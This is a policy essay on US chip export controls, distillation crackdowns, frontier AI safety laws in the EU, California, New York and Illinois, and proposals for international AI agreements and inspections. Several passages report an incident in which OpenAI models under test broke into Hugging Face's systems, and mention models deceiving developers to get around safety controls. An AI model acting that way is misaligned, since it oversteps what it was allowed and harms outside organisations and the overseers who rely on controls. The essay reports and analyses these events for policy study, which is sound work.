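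The first reports of specific delays appeared in November 2026. Tom's Hardware attributed the late release of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to reduced access to chips. But in the Reuters report it was based on, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, one of the unnamed sources said that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay so far, and that the rental rule could add to it. The rule took effect only on 19 November, and existing operators still had 90 days to get licences, so it can't explain much of a delay that had already happened.

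The forecast of longer gaps between Moonshot's releases is also conditional, since it assumes that the company loses all its foreign computing power. One source thought that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The company is looking for more capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

There is better evidence that the rule is changing business decisions. Moonshot reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region. These changes show that the rule is making chips harder to rent, but they don't show how far Chinese models will fall behind.

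The effects will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while other developers use a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. He expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance that leading Western developers achieve.

### Limits on access to models

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from training its own model on the outputs of an American one, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore tried to block it by detecting suspicious accounts and hiding their models' detailed reasoning. Anthropic says distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data because of its measures.

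That would be a large reduction, but it is the company's own figure, and it measures data rather than capability. Anthropic had earlier traced more than 180 million messages to five Chinese companies. If its measures had applied to all of them, between 1.8 million and 18 million would still have got through. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to improve its small model so much. Not all examples are equally valuable, and DeepSeek could choose its own, but the comparison suggests a determined company might still learn a good deal from the messages that get through.

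Distillers can also switch to other American models. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's, according to a source in The Business Times. This leakage among American companies would be smaller if all of them took similar precautions, which Congress could require.

The US government went further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips. The government later reversed the ban on Fable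 5.

A ban on access by nationality is poorly suited to AI models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, so a strict ban could prevent many engineers from using the models they built. It also cuts off existing customers immediately, whereas a chip control mostly stops buyers from getting future supplies. If the danger is that anyone could misuse a model, better safeguards for all users make more sense than restricting access by nationality.

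### Do controls make room for safety rules?

Export controls and domestic safety rules can support each other. If the main objection to regulating American developers is that China will catch up, the government can slow China's progress with export controls and use some of the time gained for safety. The AI Futures Project is mainly worried about misaligned AI and would prefer an agreement between the two countries. But it still argues that anyone who wants America to stay ahead should put enforcement of the chip controls first.

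The chip controls appear to preserve much more of America's AI lead than most safety rules would take away. If direct exports to China cut America's compute advantage to about two to one, as in the calculation Alexander cited, the United States would lose roughly seven and a half to 13 months of its lead, before accounting for distillation. The testing and reporting rules Alexander examined would shorten the lead by about one month, even if a training run cost only $1 billion.

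Controls that slowed China's pace could also let the United States slow down for longer. Suppose that the US leads by seven months, and that the controls reduce China's speed by a fifth, regardless of the US pace. If the US dropped to half speed, China would need about 23 months to catch up instead of 14, and safety researchers would gain almost 12 extra months instead of seven. If the US slowed by only a fifth, it could keep its full lead for as long as the controls held.

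A constant surcharge sets China back once, and its progress can then continue at the old rate, so the 60 per cent price increase doesn't show that the controls reduce that rate. To do so, they must keep China's supply of compute growing more slowly than it otherwise would. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2028 suggests this is possible, provided the other routes to compute don't make up the difference.

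Some measures could serve both export controls and safety regulation. To comply with the rental rule, chip sellers need records of who uses a foreign data centre and who owns those customers. A safety regulator would need similar information to find large training runs. Domestic rules on model security would also protect the lead that export controls are meant to preserve.

Export controls create an opportunity to spend extra time on safety, but nothing in the rules requires anyone to use the time that way. Four years after the controls began, Congress still hasn't passed a binding safety law for frontier developers.

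Graylin and Rosenwasser want domestic safety rules but don't think America needs to hold China back first. They point out that China had registered more than 700 models under its own rules by the end of 2025, and that its industry still moves fast. This is a fair answer to people who think any regulation would make America lose the AI race, but a weaker one to someone proposing a long slowdown, because the Chinese rules don't limit how fast companies develop new models.

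### Do the controls speed up China's chip industry?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions did not give the United States a lasting lead over China, and may have narrowed the gap by forcing China to build cheaper AI on its own technology. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks China's move to domestic chips could make it less vulnerable to restrictions over time. If so, the United States is using up influence over Chinese AI that it might later need to enforce an agreement.

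The gap might have narrowed further without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't prove that they failed. Chinese developers were also distilling American models, renting chips abroad and using stockpiles. Selling more chips wouldn't necessarily keep China dependent either, since Beijing held back the H200s that Washington was willing to sell. The controls may have made Beijing distrust American suppliers, but relaxing the controls in 2026 didn't undo that.

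This dispute depends on whether Chinese chipmakers gain more from guaranteed customers than they lose from having worse machines. The AI Futures Project thinks the machines matter more, since it expects strict controls on equipment and components to delay Chinese independence in chipmaking from the early to the late 2030s. If the most dangerous period of AI development comes before 2030, even independence in the early 2030s may be too late to help China much, but if it comes later, a policy that speeds up Chinese chipmaking could do lasting damage to the American lead.

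### Lost sales and wary customers

The forecast loss of $44 billion to $62 billion is large, even for Nvidia. But Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other customers are waiting for chips. While chips are scarce, other customers will buy most of those denied to Chinese companies. The rule would reduce Nvidia's revenue if demand elsewhere weakened.

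Export controls also impose costs on other countries, which Nvidia's accounts don't show. Data centres in Southeast Asia may have to turn away their best customers. The new rule also tightens checks on chip designers, and Holland & Knight warn that designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so those without existing approval face immediate disruption. An American ally could reasonably decide to depend less on American technology.

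Graylin and Rosenwasser think the same has happened with models. The day after the order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone could download it and run it without worrying about borders. Use of Chinese open-weight models has also grown on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. They made up less than 2 per cent of use in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

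The June order came too late to explain most of that growth. Chinese models are also cheap, and OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of all AI users. Z.ai couldn't have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, though it could have timed the release and its advertising. Still, customers have good reason to worry about a service that a government can switch off overnight. That worry is a stronger objection to sudden limits on models than to chip controls, which make it harder for Chinese companies to develop competing models.

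### Does Beijing see safety as containment?

Chinese leaders may see American safety proposals as another way to hold their country back. They have some reason to, since the CSIS analysis of the 2022 export controls lists strangling China's AI industry among the controls' aims. The United States would be asking China to slow AI development for everyone's safety while already slowing Chinese AI for its own advantage.

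BIS released the rental rule only days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China promised "necessary measures" in response (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expected Beijing to answer any further restrictions in kind.

The meeting went ahead anyway, and the two leaders agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". Trump didn't mention chips in his opening remarks, and China's official account left them out. The controls evidently haven't ended high-level talks, but one summit can't show whether they have damaged Chinese trust in American safety proposals.

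Controls can also give Washington something to trade. The AI Futures Project suggests an administration that wants to be friendly to China should use the goodwill to negotiate a treaty on AI development. That would require linking chip sales to commitments on safety. Trump told Fox News in November that the US could allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, but the only condition CNA reports him giving was that the chips would no longer be the most advanced.

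## What have the partial rules now in force changed?

The European Union and three American states have passed binding safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress hasn't. The laws require the largest companies to publish safety plans, which they used to do by choice, and punish companies that ignore their plans. There is little evidence so far that the laws have made frontier AI safer, and two of the four don't take effect until January 2027.

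### The four main laws

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act words these extra duties broadly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice.

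California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. New York defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' S.B. 315 is similar but requires outside audits.

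The table takes most of its details from CSIS, and the American starting dates from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Time allowed to report an incident | Outside audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity (Code of Practice) | The Code expects outside evaluation, with exceptions | Duties began in 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
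| California S.B. 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Optional | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Optional | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Developers of covered frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Required | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

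The EU can impose much larger fines than California or New York. Its limit is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* puts New York's limit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the European Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market.

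### What the laws have in common

CSIS found four duties in all nine of the frameworks it compared, which include enacted laws, unfinished bills and voluntary commitments. A developer must:

- write a safety framework and put it into practice
- publish the framework, often with sensitive parts removed
- assess the risks of its models
- take measures to reduce those risks.

Leading companies had already accepted most of these duties, and more demanding ones have had little success. No later state bill in the comparison included the shutdown requirement from California's S.B. 1047. An earlier version of S.B. 53 would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill's sponsors dropped the audits and raised the threshold in response to opponents.

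The laws differ more in whom they cover. The EU's compute threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American one, and the EU's code also deals with large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and about 15 between the two. On that count, S.B. 53 would bind only xAI and OpenAI. The real number of companies must be higher, since Anthropic has written a framework to comply with S.B. 53 and New York's authorities expect the company to register. Outside estimates of training compute evidently miss some models.

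### Will federal law override the states?

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law for AI.

President Trump has tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, says that neither the president nor a federal agency can void a state law.

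Congress does have that power, and its proposals have become less sweeping. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, large developers would have faced federal duties, including an independent audit every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

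Trahan is now rewriting that bill so that it would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Her version is more likely to pass now that Democrats have won both chambers in the November elections, but Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Trump could also veto it.

A state may weaken its own law before Congress or a court acts. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

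### How the rules reach companies elsewhere

New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state. A San Francisco company that offers its model to New Yorkers can therefore fall under the law without an office in New York.

The EU relies on its customers in the same way. Although it is a distant third in AI behind the United States and China, its AI Office oversees both OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But a Chinese start-up with few European customers has much less to lose than Google.

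Foreign governments can also retaliate. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission may therefore hesitate to use its strongest powers against American companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so California can regulate their work directly, including work on models they never sell, as well as what they sell to customers in the state.

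### Is there a Brussels effect in AI?

CSIS doubts that a Brussels effect explains the similarity between European and American laws. The first influential document was President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which used a compute threshold that most state bills still follow and became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. The same experts and companies then worked on several of the laws. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported S.B. 1047 in California and then chaired the group that wrote part of the EU's code.

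Evidence of a Brussels effect would be something that a company began doing worldwide because the EU required it. Safety frameworks are a poor example. Before the EU's duties applied, twenty companies had promised at a May 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's full code, but much of it resembles what leading developers were already doing.

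Summaries of training content are a better example, since they aren't among the duties that CSIS found in the American laws. Once a developer publishes one to comply with EU rules, people everywhere can read it. But in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that still hadn't published theirs, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

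Labels are easier to confine to Europe. Since August 2026, chatbots there have had to tell users they are automated, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can detect. More than 180 organisations signed a code on how to do this. A company could add the marks only for European users, but there is little public evidence about how many do.

Companies including Meta and Apple have also delayed some AI releases in Europe. Meta has refused to sign the Code of Practice, though it still has to obey the Act. No developer seems to have changed how it trains or protects a frontier model everywhere because of EU law yet, though that would matter most for safety.

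### Models that stay inside the company

The American laws apply in part to models that a company uses only internally. In California and New York, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. This requirement doesn't prevent the company from using the model, and the fuller public report is due only when the company deploys the model to others.

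The EU has less power over models that companies use only internally, because its leverage comes from controlling access to customers. China's rules also exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public. The risk assessments that Amodei wants before internal use would go further than any of these rules.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened in this gap. OpenAI was still testing the models responsible, one of which it hadn't released. S.B. 53 was in force, but it isn't clear that the attack counts as a "critical safety incident", because that category may not cover a break-in that injures nobody. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), most incidents in the category involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to get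 around safety controls.

OpenAI itself has since asked California to close part of the gap by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The EU's code is already broader on this point, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

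### Open-weight models from abroad

A company that trains strong models cheaply can escape the heaviest duties in California and New York, even if many Americans use its models. New York legislators tried to prevent this in an earlier version of the RAISE Act by covering distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. CSIS thinks they added that clause because of DeepSeek's R1. They later removed it, probably because it would have missed small, powerful models made without distillation.

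When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 in 2024, he objected that a law limited to the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". A year later he signed S.B. 53, which also concentrates on the largest models.

The EU is better placed because its compute threshold is lower and the AI Office can designate a smaller model as dangerous. The EU could order a foreign developer to stop offering an open-weight model in Europe, but that would not remove copies already downloaded or stop an attack from abroad.

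### Enforcement so far

The EU gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. Besides sending the letters about training content, the AI Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. These documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

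The only steps publicly reported in this period were questions, with no fines. That is normal at the start of an investigation, and the AI Office was still adding 38 people for the work. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027.

Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek penalties under S.B. 53. On 16 November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The suit alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim is specific to AI, and press accounts of the suit don't mention S.B. 53.

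Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation and a court order that would make OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments. The order would matter far more to safety than the money. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. The court hasn't decided the case, but older laws have so far given California a more direct way to demand safer testing than its new AI law has.

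### Voluntary measures by single companies

The most partial measure is one that a single company imposes on itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, and it put new general releases on hold until it could detect misuse better.

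Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help develop more capable ones, with an exemption for safety and security work. In the essay that announced the waiting period, Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

He called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest American competitor, a six-week delay would erase half of it. But research continues during the delay. If Lifland is right that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days, Anthropic is giving up much less than half its lead and gaining very little time for safety.

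Outsiders also can't check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew when pretraining was meant to start and only Anthropic will decide when it is safe to begin. The blogger still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

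Anthropic's main competitors were moving quickly while it held back. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals. Google claimed first place for the last of them on a ranking of coding agents. These releases came before Amodei's announcement, so they don't show how Google will respond to it.

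OpenAI has copied Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. thezvi praises the promise but says that the laboratories have not fully kept it, because wider access could expose their trade secrets. This fits the expectation that companies copy the easier parts of a safety measure first.

Amodei agrees that voluntary action isn't enough. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

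### The White House Accord

In late September 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers more companies than Anthropic's promises but has no legal force. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord is a self-described "statement of principles" under which companies voluntarily accept "robust internal controls". Amodei says the accord also recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators.

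A company that broke the accord would not face a fine under it, but a public promise can still create legal trouble. Bonta's suit alleges that OpenAI misled people by saying it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court accepts this argument, companies may have to take more care to keep voluntary promises, or they may make vaguer ones.

### The complaint about compliance costs

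Matt Schruers, head of a technology industry association, argued at a Washington event on 1 December that different rules in each state are especially costly for small businesses. He said some services might leave a state if compliance became too difficult. He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

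That conflict is real, but the frontier laws don't cause it. California and New York bind only companies that have trained enormous models, and apply most duties only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. Their incident deadlines are compatible, because a report that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day limit. Illinois will add the cost of compulsory audits, which the other two states don't require.

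In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025) answered the general complaint about regulation by saying there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. He directs EPIC, which campaigns for state regulation, but later figures give his claim some support. California attracted $366 billion of venture capital for the industry in 2026, about 90 per cent of all US venture capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Half of the $366 billion was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which S.B. 53 was written to regulate.

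The rules don't seem to have slowed development much either. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. S.B. 53 was in force for most of that year. Progress might have been even faster without it, but METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to AI itself, and any effect of the law must have been small by comparison. This is reassuring for people who fear losing the lead, but less so for those who hoped regulation would gain time for safety research.

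### Has the risk fallen?

Nobody can measure directly whether an AI disaster has become less likely. The available evidence is about what companies do, and most of it dates from before the laws took effect. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological attacks. Another project graded companies on how well they had kept their Seoul promises. Anthropic got a B−, and the other leading laboratories got a C or worse.

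These poor grades are a reason to expect that making the promises compulsory will help somewhat. A company that ignored its published framework in 2025 risked only embarrassment, but California can now seek a penalty. California also requires large developers to let employees report serious dangers anonymously, which could reveal problems that a published framework leaves out.

But penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for S.B. 53 and kept its older safety policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies may give regulators one set of documents and work from another. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a related worry about Amodei's proposals. They argue that scientists can't yet reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so official reviews could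 let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

The record of incidents is not encouraging. The Hugging Face attack happened six months after S.B. 53 took effect, and Bonta called it one of 80 known incidents. The EU's duties also applied by then, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. The laws evidently did not prevent these failures, but no one can know how many others they prevented.

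Better data should come from California, which will publish anonymised yearly summaries of safety incidents from 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). New York is setting up a research centre, with $55 million in funding, to evaluate advanced models and help review companies' frameworks. The first counts will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that models are causing more incidents or that companies have become better at noticing and reporting them. An anonymised summary may leave out the details needed to tell which.

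## Can rules in a few countries grow into an agreement?

Rules in a few countries could grow into an agreement on frontier AI, because few governments would have to sign it. The United States, China and the countries that supply the chips would all have to take part. By early December 2026, however, the United States and China had agreed only to talk and to tell each other about AI incidents, and it was unclear whether either arrangement was working.

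### Who has to take part

By Epoch AI's count, about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States or China. The other essential countries make things that neither power can yet replace. Many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, according to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, controls dual-use goods that each have between six and 59 manufacturers.

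| Participant | What it could contribute | What it could block |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rules for the leading developers, and licences for most advanced chips | Any agreement, since most frontier work would remain outside |
| China | Rules for the only close rivals, and access to their data centres | Any long slowdown, by continuing alone |
| Taiwan | TSMC's records of nearly every advanced chip it makes | Controls on new chips |
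| Netherlands | Control over ASML's machines | Efforts to stop outsiders from building advanced chip factories |
| South Korea | Control over much of the fast memory that AI chips need | Limits on memory, China's worst shortage |
| Japan | Control over materials and some chipmaking equipment | Limits on those supplies |
| United Kingdom and EU | Experienced testers and, in the EU's case, a large market | Little |

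An agreement among a few countries is easier to negotiate, but nearly every one of them has something close to a veto. Including Taiwan would be difficult because Beijing claims the island and would object to its signing as a state. Taiwan might not need to sign, though, since US export law already applies to TSMC.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with individual companies admitting embedded evaluators from groups such as METR, much as banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge both its finished models and the way it trains them. Amodei considers embedding evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

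Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and compliance can be verified. Amodei doesn't insist on this order.

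One company can begin the plan without waiting for anyone, but the last step is a weakness. The same essay calls for tighter restrictions on China, which Amodei believes could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). China would be negotiating while it fell further behind, which might make its leaders more willing to accept limits, or convince them that the limits were meant to keep China behind.

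The AI Futures Project has also moved towards putting domestic regulation first. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, says it may be better to begin with domestic rules and then try to expand them, partly because slower American progress would also slow China.

### Belfield's four institutions

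Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes starting with national laws and using access to chips to spread them. He borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

1. **National regulation.** Developers tell their government before they start a training run above a compute threshold. Over time, the government could require a risk assessment, stronger security, reports on data-centre use and independent tests, and could refuse permission to train or release a model.
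2. **An International AI Agency.** It would bring national rules into line and check that governments enforce them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI.
3. **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Only countries that meet the agency's standards could import the best chips.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training together at secure sites. Agreements with adversaries come in the project's last phase.

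Belfield expects this to take years or decades, but each institution would be useful before the next one exists. Countries that want chips have a reason to pass a law and, once they have passed it, a reason to want their neighbours to do the same.

The offer of chips works best with countries that have no other source. It is weakest with China, which makes some of its own and in 2026 held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump has since revoked it. The first institution is therefore less advanced in the United States than it was in 2024, although three states now have their own laws.

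### MIRI's halt on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the strictest of the three designs. Its Technical Governance Team wants countries to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can do it safely. The team relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction.

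The United States and China would join the agreement early and pay for much of the initial monitoring. Each member would gather its advanced chips into registered clusters, where inspectors could check how the chips are used. Members would also control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, which would stop outsiders from building up large clusters. Bans on research would apply to a member's citizens and companies anywhere, so a researcher couldn't escape them by moving abroad.

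The draft also lets a technical body change compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. A change lasts 30 days unless the coalition's council objects. This process is much faster than amending a treaty, but governments would have to trust the body with decisions worth billions of dollars to their companies.

| | Amodei | Belfield | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Slow progress so that safety work keeps up | Make frontier training visible, tested and secure | Stop work towards superintelligence |
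| Starting point | Commitments by companies | National laws | A coalition of governments |
| When China joins | Probably last | When it accepts the agency's standards | Early |
| Pressure on outsiders | Tighter chip controls | No imports of the best chips | No chips, trade restrictions and, if necessary, sabotage |
| Main checks | Evaluators inside companies | Chip registry, usage reports and inspections | Registered clusters, interviews and inspections within 24 hours |

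Belfield's first two institutions could serve either of the other plans, since Amodei's pacing and MIRI's halt both require governments to know who is training which AI systems. The main disagreement is over how long China can stay outside an agreement. Amodei would accept years of coordination among democracies alone, whereas MIRI thinks a halt by the leading country would probably fail because the second country would catch up and continue.

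### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment is a promise to do more if others do the same. For example, a country could limit its largest training runs for six months and renew the limit only if inspectors confirm that its rival has limited its own.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes a version for companies. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some research, the other developers do the same, and they investigate during the pause. Antitrust law is again an obstacle.

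Conditional commitments answer part of the fear of being overtaken, because they limit how long one country can be slow while its rival isn't. Suppose both countries agree to advance at a share *v* of their normal speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. If the United States discovers this and responds after *T* months, it has lost this much of its lead:

(1 − *v*) × *T*

| Agreed speed | Lead lost after 3 months of cheating | After 6 months | After 12 months |
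|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 0.75 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Half of normal | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Complete halt | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |

Starting with a seven-month lead, the United States would stay ahead in every case except the last. It could risk a complete halt if inspectors can find cheating within three months, but little more than a slowdown to half speed if they need a year.

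These numbers become much worse if the cheating country uses AI to speed up its research. If AI doubled its pace during three months of cheating, an American developer at half speed would lose 4.5 months instead of 1.5. The promise also does not protect against a rival that expects to gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices.

China has a different reason to hesitate. If both countries drop to half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs 14 months to make the progress that would otherwise have taken seven. Equal limits would prolong the American lead, so China could reasonably ask for something in return, such as chips or access to American models.

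Each side may also wait for the other to begin. MIRI would start with openness about existing work and small steps to build confidence, then develop verification methods, and only later add binding limits. A government that promises to take the early steps gives up little if nobody follows.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run, and what companies do with models they haven't released. Inspecting chips and data centres would help a great deal with the first two but much less with the third.

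Chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique number, record every change of owner and carry out random checks. Later chips could also report their location. Large computing sites are hard to hide too. He calculates that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did, which would require tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

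An auditor could check for unreported training runs by sending mathematical puzzles to a random sample of a company's chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is busy, so the company's secrets are safe. Inspectors would still have to visit sites to make sure nobody had tampered with the chips.

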